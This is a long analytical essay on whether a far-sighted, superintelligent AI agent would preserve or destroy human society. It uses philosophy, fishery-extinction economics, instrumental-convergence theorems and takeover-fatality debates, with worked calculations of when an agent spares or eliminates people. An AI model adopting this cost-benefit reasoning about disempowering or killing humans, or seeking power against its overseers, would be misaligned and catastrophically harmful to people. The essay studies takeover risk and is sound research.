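Some philosophers define what is good or right by what an ideally informed person would want or approve of. These definitions require more than information, so they don't directly support premise 4. They would if the good were simply whatever a fully informed agent wants, because an agent that knows everything could then hardly go wrong.

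In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can imagine them vividly. It is also disinterested, with no stake in any particular person or thing, and dispassionate, without emotions such as jealousy or personal love. It is consistent and otherwise normal. Firth needs these extra conditions because a well-informed observer could still favour its own family.

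The counter comes close to qualifying as Firth's observer. It wants marbles in general, so it has no favourite marble and no personal attachments. It fails mainly because Firth requires the observer to be otherwise normal, which includes having ordinary human reactions. If the observer cares about people, that is partly because Firth's definition makes it very like a person.

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton use full information to explain what is good for a particular individual. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him as a child might lose the fear this way. The treatment, when it works, depends on how human desires form and fade, so it might not change an agent that wants to count marbles.

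In "Moral Realism" (1986), Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants milk to settle his stomach. Lonnie is dehydrated, and a fully informed version of him would want him to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie is a good adviser because he starts from Lonnie's own constitution and circumstances. For the counter, the adviser would be a better-informed counter, and its advice would still be about marbles. Railton reaches morality only by adding an impartial concern for everyone affected, and he accepts that someone might have no reason to act morally.

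David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare all the lives open to her, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside. Descriptions may not be enough, so she might have to live the lives one after another, forget each before starting the next and remember them all at the end. Sobel points out that some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. An Amish farmer who has known no other way of life experiences his own differently than someone who remembered a hundred others would. Rosati argues that appreciating very different lives takes very different characters, which no one person could have at once. A person changed enough to appreciate them all might no longer be someone whose preferences should guide the original person.

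These objections were aimed at theories of what is good for a person. They don't show that a quasi-omniscient agent is impossible, since it can predict what people will do and say without living their lives. But the objections count against the hope that such an agent would care about people once it really understood what being human was like. It may have no single viewpoint from which to understand every human life in that sense. Even if it did, understanding people may not be enough to make it care about them, since a skilled torturer knows a good deal about how his victim feels.

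### Values learned from human texts

Unlike the counter, many real AI systems are trained on human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, absorb people's values along with their knowledge. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", such a model is far more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen expects that a model asked to maximise paperclip production won't suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. The values a model absorbs are plural and sometimes inconsistent, like those of the people who wrote the texts, and he thinks this helps to prevent it from pursuing a single goal obsessively.

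Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models. His deeper reason is that no real intelligence can consider everything. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A mind has to ignore nearly all such possibilities, and Heylighen argues that it needs values to judge which ones are relevant.

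This may well be true of minds with limited computing power. But a quasi-omniscient agent knows where every option leads, so it doesn't need values to narrow the search. Heylighen's argument for a link between knowledge and values is strongest for agents with little foresight, and it doesn't apply to the agent in premise 1.

His claim about training implies that a language model's values, such as a reluctance to kill people, come from the text it learned from and the behaviour its trainers rewarded. A model that predicts equally well but was trained differently might lack that reluctance. Dung points out that developers also train commercial language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Systems trained this way can become extremely good at pursuing pointless rewards. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to move in circles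 indefinitely because that scored points. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire a superintelligence's full range of abilities under any reward. If it couldn't, ability and goals would be more closely linked than the orthogonality thesis suggests.

Fox and Shulman (2010) reach a compatible conclusion in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They consider whether greater intelligence could lead to good behaviour through self-interest, lasting benevolent dispositions or valuing human welfare for its own sake, and they find each route insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design. Training on human texts might be part of such a design. In that case, if the system spared people, it would do so because of its training rather than its foresight.

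Heylighen describes the values of current models as acquired preferences, which are less persistent than values rooted in an organism's need to survive. He warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour the copies that spread best, and these could compete with humans for electricity. Even if such agents began with every value in the human library, they could lose those values without getting worse at predicting what people would do.

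## When a fully informed owner chooses extinction

An agent that doesn't care about people might still keep them because they are useful, and a living society could go on being useful forever. By destroying it, the agent would give up an endless series of benefits for a single gain. Economists who study fisheries and forests have known since the 1970s that an agent might do this even if it could see the whole series, although Premise 2 suggests that it would refuse.

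The models assume that one owner controls a living stock, such as a herd or a fishing ground. The owner knows how fast the stock will grow and what it will sell for at every future date, and nobody else can harvest it. These assumptions rule out two common explanations for extinction, ignorance and a race between hunters.

### The best size for a herd

Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that killing every animal can still be the most profitable plan. The simplest version starts with a herd of x animals that grows each year by

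F(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

where r is now the herd's growth rate when it is small, and K is the largest herd the land can support. As the herd gets bigger, the animals compete for food and growth slows, until at K it stops. Catching an animal costs next to nothing, and each one sells for the same price, p. The owner's discount rate is δ.

The owner has to decide whether to leave one more animal alive. If it sells the animal, it gets p now, which is worth as much to it as δp every year. If it leaves the animal, the herd produces F′(x) more animals a year, worth pF′(x). At the best size the two are equal. The price cancels out, leaving

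F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K) = δ

and therefore

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

If the herd's growth rate r is 5 per cent, an owner with a discount rate δ of zero keeps 0.5K animals. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the owner keeps 0.2K. At 6 per cent the formula gives a negative number, so the best plan is to keep none. Extinction becomes the best plan as soon as δ reaches r. A higher price wouldn't prevent this, because it raises the value of a dead animal as much as the value of its offspring.

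Suppose the land can support 100,000 animals and the herd starts at that size. The table shows the present value of three plans, with the price of one animal as the unit.

| Animals kept | Sold now | Sold each year afterwards | Present value at 3% | Present value at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,250 | 91,667 | 70,833 |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 800 | 106,667 | 93,333 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

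If the owner can invest at 6 per cent, it does best by killing and selling all the animals, even though it foresees every animal it will never be able to sell. It won't regret this later, because the invested money will earn the price of 6,000 animals a year, far more than the herd could ever have supplied.

The owner therefore accepts an irreversible loss with complete foresight, so premise 2 is false unless "loss" means something that leaves the owner worse off on balance.

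Clark concluded that it could be most profitable to hunt even blue whales out of commercial existence. Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, explain that this conclusion assumed that whales would not become valuable fast enough to make up for breeding slowly. If the price of an animal is rising, the owner also gains by waiting, and the rule becomes

F′(x) = δ − (yearly growth rate of the price)

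An owner that discounts at 6 per cent and knows that the price will rise by 3 per cent a year keeps 0.2K animals, just as if it discounted at 3 per cent. Foresight can save the herd here, because an owner that didn't see the increase coming would have sold everything. But if the price were going to rise by only half a per cent a year, the herd would die even though the owner foresaw the increase.

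### What can save the last animals

Hunting usually gets more expensive as animals get scarcer, because hunters have to search longer. Suppose catching a whale costs 20 million divided by the number of whales left. If a whale sells for 10,000, hunting loses money once fewer than 2,000 remain, however impatient the owner is.

In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, Sinn (1982) raised this objection to a 1977 model by the economist Vernon Smith, in which slow growth was enough to drive a species extinct. Sinn showed that if the cost of a catch rises without limit as the stock vanishes, extinction is never the best plan. He noted that Clark had been more careful. Clark's result requires the price to exceed the cost of a catch down to the last animal. That condition is more plausible for animals that gather in dense groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy, than for fish scattered across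 an ocean.

Many economists think that hunting alone seldom wipes out a species, for much the same reason as Sinn. Fraser, Roberts and Brock, in *The economics of species extinction*, cite a study which found that the bounty Tasmania's government paid for killing thylacines, a marsupial predator, was unlikely to have caused their extinction. They say heavy hunting more often causes extinction in combination with something else, such as habitat loss.

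An owner's impatience also matters less if each extra animal is worth less to it than the last. *The optimal extinction of a renewable natural resource* (Cropper, Lee and Pannu, 1979) shows that in this case a discount rate above the herd's growth rate leads to extinction only if the herd starts small. A large enough herd might survive even an infinite discount rate. For example, a village that cares only about today's dinner will leave most of a lake's fish alone once everyone is full. The fish can survive indefinitely if they breed as fast as the village eats them.

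### When the herd is already small

Some species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. If whales needed a population of 3,000 to survive, hunters who gave up at 2,000 would already have doomed them. Sinn conceded this, and Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that extinction is a sole owner's best plan even at a low discount rate if hunting is profitable below the minimum and the herd is already close enough to it.

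A fully informed owner may choose extinction because a herd just above its minimum recovers very slowly. Suppose the minimum is 1,000, 1,001 animals remain, and the surplus of one can grow by at most 5 per cent a year. The herd would need at least 138 years to reach 2,000. If that is its most productive size, it could then supply at most 50 animals a year. At a price of 1 per animal and a discount rate of 2 per cent, those sales would be worth 2,500 when they began but only about 160 today. The owner can sell the whole herd now for 1,001. Because the discount rate is well below 5 per cent, a rule that compared only the two rates would have favoured conservation.

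Clark conjectured, and other economists later proved, that there can be a critical stock above which an owner conserves and below which an otherwise identical owner kills everything. Olson and Roy (1996) recount this result in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* and show that the pattern can be stranger if the size of the stock directly affects the owner's returns, for instance by making animals easier to catch.

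In their worked example, the stock never grows by more than about 30 per cent in a period. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the owner stops harvesting when the stock is low and lets it recover. At 45 per cent, extinction is best from a small stock but conservation is still best from a large one, even though the discount rate is higher than the growth rate at every stock size. At 47 per cent, the owner conserves only a medium-sized stock. It has so little reason to invest in future stock that it would harvest a large one down to a level from which extinction is best, so it takes everything at once. Perfect foresight alone therefore doesn't tell us which of these things the owner will do.

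Uncertainty about where the danger begins can make an owner more careful. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, found that when owners don't fully understand what would trigger a species' extinction, the possible loss leads them to use the resource more conservatively. An owner who knew exactly where the threshold was could safely go right up to it, or cross it on purpose.

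### An owner who likes having animals

The owner might also value live animals for their own sake. Suppose that each one is worth v a year to it simply by being alive. In the simplest model the rule becomes

F′(x) = δ − v/p

With a discount rate of 6 per cent and a growth rate of 5 per cent, the herd dies out unless v is more than 1 per cent of the price, so a little affection may make no difference to the outcome. If v is 3 per cent of the price, the owner keeps 0.2K animals, and at 11 per cent it never sells any.

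In other models, the animals fare better. Fraser and colleagues report that in 2017 Bertram and Quaas gave value to the abundance of many species together and found that extinction was then never the best outcome. In both cases, the animals' protection comes from the owner's values.

### Extinction without hunting

Owners can also destroy a species without wanting to kill any of it. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, objected that Clark's approach came from fisheries, where few people have another use for the water. On land, a species needs space that could grow crops or feed cattle. Swanson therefore treated land as an investment the owner keeps making in a species, and asked whether the species earns enough to justify it.

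Swanson describes the danger that "a species will be seen as an inferior asset". Suppose an acre of forest would sell for 1,000 and other investments pay 5 per cent. Leaving it as forest then costs the owner 50 a year. If the forest's animals bring in only 30 an acre a year, the owner clears it, and any animals that can't live elsewhere die. This can also happen to plants and insects that nobody has ever traded or named.

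A higher price can help a species in this model, because the owner may then give the animals more land. In Clark's simplest model, where the land is free and has no other use, the price makes no difference.

Losing land also makes a species easier to hunt to extinction. Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, explain that a depleted population normally recovers by growing faster, but a shrinking habitat limits how fast it can grow. North American buffalo numbers first fell as the animals lost habitat, then collapsed when a new tanning method created a market for raw hides. No far-sighted owner planned this, so the case is evidence of how habitat loss and hunting combine, not of what foresight does.

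An agent that wanted the planet's surface for its own projects would be more like Swanson's owner than Clark's. It could have a reason to eliminate people without hating them or wanting anything from their bodies, though how much it would gain from the space they use is a separate question.

### Seeing a benefit and counting it

Perrings and Kinzig note that people neglect long-term costs either because they don't know about them or because they discount them heavily. An agent with foresight would know about these costs but could still discount them heavily.

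Under continuous discounting at rate δ, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B × exp(−δt) today. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for exp(−10), or about 1/22,000, of its size. Suppose an agent knows for certain that human society will be worth 20,000 to it in 1,000 years and nothing at any other time. That benefit is worth about 0.91 today, so the agent would knowingly destroy society for an immediate gain of 1.

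At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an agent that could see only a thousand years ahead would value a permanent benefit almost exactly as highly as an agent with unlimited foresight would. A benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth 100 today at that rate. The first century provides about 63 of that 100, and everything after the first thousand years provides less than 0.005.

Foresight removes one reason to discount. People sometimes give less weight to distant benefits because they may not live to enjoy them, but a quasi-omniscient agent knows whether it will survive under each plan. It could still discount because it is impatient or because it has other investments that grow quickly. Economists often set the discount rate equal to the return on such investments.

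### A perfectly patient owner

A defender of the foresight argument could add patience as a premise. If δ is zero, Clark's owner keeps the herd at half its maximum size, where it grows by the most animals a year. The herd then never dies out, as long as it starts above any minimum viable population. A patient owner would also save the herd of 1,001 animals, because the 138-year wait would no longer count against saving it.

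Patience gives the owner no reason to keep the other half of the herd, though, and it is a reason to keep the first half only if no other investment grows faster. Suppose the owner is perfectly patient and cares only about how rich it will be in a thousand years. If it can invest money at 6 per cent, it should sell the whole herd today, because the money will grow faster than the herd can. The longer the owner is willing to wait, the more it gains by selling.

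A patient owner may be more destructive than an impatient one. Suppose a forest yields 3 a year for ever, and the owner could spend 200 to replace it with a plantation that yields 4 a year for ever. An impatient owner who discounts future gains at 1 per cent a year values the extra 1 a year at only 100, and so leaves the forest alone. A perfectly patient owner clears it, because the extra yield recovers the 200 after 200 years and is net gain from then on.

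Patience also gives an owner no reason to preserve a stock that will never be useful, because benefits of zero in every century add up to zero at any discount rate.

### From herds to human society

A herd works as a counterexample because premise 2 isn't limited to one kind of loss. If a fully informed owner can rationally destroy a herd permanently, foresight and irreversibility aren't enough to rule out destroying something else. Whether an agent would destroy human society depends on how the benefits of keeping it compare with those of the alternatives, and people differ from a herd in ways that affect that comparison.

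Clark's owner makes money by killing animals and selling them. An agent would probably get very little from human bodies, so it would lack that motive, and the formula for the best herd size doesn't predict how many people it would keep. Human society may also have its own critical size, because half of a society, unlike half a herd, might not include enough doctors, engineers or farmers to keep it working. An agent that took only some of the resources people live on could leave a society no longer worth restoring.

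Unlike a herd, people can also resist an agent or bargain with it. A herd can grow only as fast as its animals breed, but people can become more useful by inventing things, even if their numbers stay the same. If their yearly value to an agent grew by 2 per cent a year and the agent discounted at 1 per cent, each century would be worth more to the agent than the one before it, even after discounting. Unlimited foresight would then matter a great deal, because nearly all the value would lie in the distant future. But the agent would still need to have no better use for the resources people use, and people would have to keep becoming more useful for a very long time.

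## What humans would cost and what could replace them

The opportunity cost of human society is the value of the best other use of the land, energy and matter that people take up. An agent that cares nothing for people themselves keeps them only if

H ≥ A − C

H is what a living society yields to the agent, minus the cost of guarding against it. A is what the agent would get from the best other use of the same resources, and C is the cost of removing the people. All three cover the whole future and include any discounting. An agent with complete foresight knows all three values, but that doesn't increase H.

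So being useful isn't enough for the agent to keep people around, because the best other use of their resources might be to build something that does the same job better.

### Labour, advice and a backup

The simplest use for people is as workers, and even an agent with unlimited foresight might depend on them. A program that foresaw everything but had no robots would rely on people to keep the power stations running. But it would also foresee the fastest way to get robots built and the day it could do without people, so foresight would shorten the time for which their labour protected them.

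Yudkowsky and Soares expect human workers to slow an agent down once it has the power it needs. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is what happened to horses after the car, which they discuss in If Anyone Builds It's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* The number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. The rest survived because they were still useful for sport and some farm work, or because somebody loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fall would have been steeper if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate.

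Unlike horses, people have often found new work when machines took over their old jobs, because no machine could yet do the new work as well. An agent that could build a machine for any job could build one for the new jobs too. Foresight wouldn't have protected the horses, since a breeder who foresaw in 1900 that cars would replace them would have stopped breeding them sooner.

Another suggestion is that an agent would value the variety of human thought. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could design artificial minds that were far more varied and took fewer resources to run. They add that a person and a chess program together play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI often make worse diagnoses than the AI alone. Chess may be a poor guide to subjects where people disagree about what a good answer is, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a quasi-omniscient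 agent doesn't need advice on any subject.

Vernor Vinge's suggestion that humans could serve as a backup is more promising, because it requires a working society that could build new machines, which an archive couldn't do.

Keeping humans as a backup is insurance, though, and a quasi-omniscient agent already knows whether a disaster will destroy the agent. An agent with less foresight might put the chance at 1 in 1,000. People would then be useful only if they survived the disaster (say, half the time), rebuilt the machines (half the time again) and happened to give them the old agent's goal (1 time in 100). The chance of all this is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 400,000. A spare copy of the agent, buried on the Moon and set to wake if the signals from Earth stopped, would have the right goal from the start.

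The skill that makes people useful as a backup also makes them dangerous. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that humans who built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter answered that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use little energy compared with the human's body. If so, the need to guard people hardly reduces H.

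Even an agent with a lasting use for humans might not keep a working society. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry and, for some odd reason, finds the human body an outstanding example of it. The AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using few resources than to let eight billion people live freely.

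They compare this with how people treat chickens. Nobody has found a better way to make eggs than to keep hens, so hens survive, but farmers have bred them to lay faster and often keep them in whatever conditions cost least. Some chickens bred for meat grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Campaigners press farms to treat chickens better because they care about chickens, and wanting cheap eggs would give them no reason to do so.

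### Why trade doesn't guarantee survival

People who expect an agent to trade with humanity often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Suppose a machine and a village each have their own plot of land. In a day, the machine can make 50 engines, 50 carpets or any mixture that adds up to 50. The village can make either 1 engine or 6 carpets. The machine is better at making both, but it gives up a whole engine for each carpet it makes, while the village gives up only a sixth of one. If the village trades its 6 carpets for 3 engines, it gets three times as many engines as it could have made. The machine gives up 3 engines for the carpets instead of the 6 it would have given up to make them itself, so it gains 3 engines a day.

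This calculation compares trading with not trading, but leaves out the option of taking the village's plot. A second machine on that plot would make another 50 engines a day, while trading gains the agent only 3. If we ignore the cost of the second machine, the village is safe only if clearing the plot would reduce the agent's gain by at least 47 engines a day.

The village could lose its land without any violence. If the machine offered the landlord 49 engines a day in rent, the village couldn't match that with the few engines it earns from carpets. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after the car arrived, but for most of them that work no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their hay.

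Empty land elsewhere doesn't protect the village, because an agent that can use every plot still gains 50 from this one. Soares makes the same point about energy. An agent could harvest the energy in life on Earth as well as the Sun's, even though the Sun provides far more. It would leave life on Earth alone only if harvesting that energy took more resources than the energy was worth.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it stores about 10⁸ joules on average. Burning everything alive on a plot would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. The agent would gain much more from the land than from the bodies on it. It might also kill people without using the land, since Earth would freeze if the agent surrounded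 the Sun with solar collectors.

### What most goals would lead an agent to do

The machine in this example always wants more engines, but many possible goals aren't like that. Bostrom and the AI theorist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any goal would give an agent reason to stay in existence, keep its goal and gather resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Several philosophers and AI researchers have tried to prove or refute the claim mathematically, and their results depend heavily on what they assume about goals.

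Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, gaining or using up resources, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on how the regions end up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in such a region, and the agent can get more resources out of it than it puts in. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes resources from their region.

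The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about what happens in the human region. Every best plan takes something from the region if G > Δu, where G is the utility the agent would gain elsewhere from the extra resources and Δu is the most that the state of the region can change its utility.

To illustrate this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or use one to turn a 0 into a 1. If the digits in the human region don't count towards its score, it burns all of them, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If they do count, it turns some of the 0s into 1s and burns most or all of the rest. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it in either case.

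Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent has to be "more or less omniscient". That limits how well it can predict real machines, but it makes the agent very similar to the one in premise 1. The agent's foresight helps it find every way to gain from using the human region and doesn't protect that region.

However, taking resources from a region can mean either buying carpets from a village or clearing the village. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent would trade only while trade gained it more than force would. They expect force to gain it more once it is much more powerful than humanity as a whole. This is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad criticizes theorems of this kind in general and denies that they strongly support fears of catastrophe.

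In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes almost nothing about what the agent wants. His agent, Sia, assigns a value to each complete way the world could go, with each value drawn at random and independently of the others. She is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards gathering resources. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few of them try to become billionaires, because they would have to give up too much to try. Similarly, taking over the world first would delay an agent that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible.

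The first bias disappears if the agent has complete foresight, because none of its acts leaves anything to chance. On Gallow's assumptions, a quasi-omniscient agent with random desires would be equally likely to destroy or spare human society if it faced a single choice between the two.

The third bias could favour either destroying people or sparing them. If destroying people led to ten possible futures and sparing them led to five, the agent's favourite would be among the ten about two times in three. But Gallow doubts that anyone can say which option offers more choices. People might get in the agent's way, but living alongside other decision-makers also gives it more decisions. Turchin points out that an agent that spares people can still destroy them later.

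Even the bias towards preserving desires is controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Gallow's results differ from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's mainly because the two papers assume different kinds of goals. Knowing how much Gallow's agent, Sia, values a world with 1,000 paperclips doesn't tell us how much she values one with 1,001, so extra resources aren't generally useful to her. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent adds up value across the universe, so it can nearly always use more. People often give machines goals where more is better, such as higher profits or more solved problems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper may therefore be the better guide to artificial agents, but Gallow is right that what real systems will want is an empirical question.

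Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also considers agents with random goals. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals is ruled out and the agent isn't indifferent to everything, so the values of different outcomes needn't be independent. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over them, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

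Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices and still predict which way a random agent will lean. For example, there might be four possible outcomes and two positions:

- In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely.
- In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of a half, which leaves a sixth for each of the others.

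An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the first position if it wants to avoid that outcome and the second if it wants that outcome to happen.

Tarsney thinks predictions are safer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in his framework would want such power, unless it was already doing very well or the downsides of trying were too great. But an agent with that much power could keep human society as easily as destroy it. Tarsney also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each agree to anything the others suggested, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

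None of these results shows that most goals would lead an agent to destroy human society, but the toy universe is another counterexample to the foresight argument.

### Would people be cheap enough to keep?

Any gain an agent got from destroying people might be tiny compared with everything else it had. Turchin estimates that the atoms in human bodies would be worth less than 10⁻¹¹ of what an AI could have. If an agent gave up that little by sparing people, it would spare them even if it cared about them only slightly.

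Turchin's figure covers only human bodies, but a society also needs land, air and sunlight. The table gives rough shares, calculated from standard astronomical figures. The last column applies each share to a world income of 100 trillion dollars a year, to show the equivalent sacrifice for humanity.

| What the agent leaves alone | Compared with | Share | Equivalent for humanity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
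| The matter in eight billion human bodies | The mass of Earth | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 dollars |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | All the Sun's light | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 45,000 dollars |
| Earth itself | The mass of the eight planets | 0.22 per cent | 220 billion dollars |
| The solar system | 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | Far less than a cent |

The share of its resources that an agent would give up to keep humans depends on how far it can reach. That share would be large for an agent that could never leave Earth. But the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts 4 billion galaxies as reachable, and an agent that could settle them could give people the whole solar system and lose only a tiny fraction of its resources.

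In reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI would give up very little by keeping humans alive. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping Earth habitable would also delay the AI's expansion, but he thought the delay would be more like a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's income is about 100 dollars a year, and he pointed out that humanity would happily spend more than that on all sorts of things, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

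Keeping humans alive would take so few resources that a slight dislike of people would be as decisive as a slight concern for them. Christiano says that either would matter more than the resources at stake. He also thinks that war between AIs is a more likely cause of human extinction than indifference. In a war, being a few days faster could decide which AI gets most of the resources, so an AI that delayed even briefly to protect people could lose a great deal.

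Soares replied that he had been writing only about an AI completely indifferent to people, which would kill them for even the smallest net gain. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he expected it to remake them to suit its own tastes, which he wouldn't count as human survival. He compared this remaking to people preserving nature but redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, he and Yudkowsky now say that AIs are unlikely to care about people even slightly if developers race to build superintelligence.

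Yudkowsky also argues that a small cost is still a cost. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relays his analogy, in which leaving Earth its sunlight would be like a billionaire giving up a couple of dollars. Billionaires could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but they generally don't. (For a fortune of 200 billion dollars, the same share would be about 90 dollars, but the point is the same.)

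The analogy shows that low cost is no reason to do something, but it doesn't show that an agent with some reason to do it would refuse. The same commenter mentions that Jeff Bezos had engines from the Apollo 11 rocket raised from the seabed and gave them to a museum. The author replies that even billionaires can't afford to solve every problem of the kinds they are asked to help with, whereas humanity as a whole is unusually conspicuous and would take few resources to save. That is a reasonable answer if the agent singles humanity out. If it has the same slight concern for every species and every mountain, the total resources needed might no longer be small.

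The essay predicts that people will survive comfortably but won't keep a large share of the future. It suggests that training on human writing, or partly successful attempts to give AIs good values, might leave AIs with a slight concern for humanity. It compares this to how people probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. One commenter called this balance fragile, because AIs that valued people a little less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them a little more would share power with them.

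Forecasts of how many people would die in an AI takeover vary widely. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. The commenter later added that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, similarly expects a large fraction of people to die if misaligned AIs take over, but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He describes his analysis, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

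An agent with only a slight concern for humanity would tend to satisfy it in whatever way used the fewest resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone alive today die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve a future for humanity but not the existing society.

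## Whether the value would be recognised in time

An agent that would gain by keeping human society could still destroy it if it acquired the power to do so before it understood what it would lose. Premise 5 excludes this case by assuming that the agent recognises the loss before it acts. This assumption is trivially true of an agent with unlimited foresight from the start. A real agent would have to acquire its foresight gradually, and it might become powerful first.

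Turchin's Young AI is in this position. It is still improving itself, unlike a "mature AI", which has finished learning. Turchin wants Young AI to read his message early in its development, while arguments can still change its plans.

An agent would probably be able to destroy humanity before it could tell what keeping humanity would be worth. People built enough nuclear weapons to wreck their own civilisation long before they could reliably predict an economy two years ahead. Destroying a society takes only one method that works, but knowing what the society would be worth requires understanding how billions of people would affect one another over centuries. Physical limits on prediction make that even harder.

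### Three orders of events

Suppose that an agent would get 100 by destroying human society now. If it spares people, they will turn out in ten years to be worth either 300 to it or nothing, and if they are worth nothing it can still destroy them then and get its 100. In the meantime there is a 2 per cent risk each year that it loses control over the outcome and gets nothing, because a rival overtakes it or people manage to stop it. (The numbers are invented.)

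The agent's chance of still being in control after ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so waiting costs it about 18 per cent of its stake. If *p* is the probability it gives to people being worth 300, then waiting and learning is worth

0.82 × [300p + 100(1 − p)]

to it. This is more than 100 when *p* is above about 11 per cent. An agent that doesn't expect to learn anything has to compare destroying people now with sparing them for good, which is worth only 0.82 × 300p. It spares them only if *p* is above about 41 per cent.

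| Order of events | When the agent spares people, at least for now |
|---|---|
| Foresight comes before power | When they will in fact be worth 300 to it |
| Power comes first, and the agent expects to learn | When it thinks the chance of this is above 11 per cent |
| Power comes first, and the agent doesn't expect to learn | When it thinks the chance of this is above 41 per cent |

Suppose people really would be worth 300, but a powerful young agent puts the chance of this at 20 per cent. If it expects to learn more, it waits and will probably find out. If it doesn't expect to learn more, it destroys them and gives up 200 that it would have wanted, even though it has made no mistake in its reasoning. If it later gains complete foresight, it will know exactly what it lost, but too late to use that knowledge.

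Even an agent that expects to learn more destroys people at once if it puts the chance that they are valuable to it at 5 per cent. Premise 5 is therefore safe only if the agent has foresight before it decides. The argument then depends entirely on premise 4, because the agent may correctly recognise that people are worth nothing to it.

### What makes waiting costly

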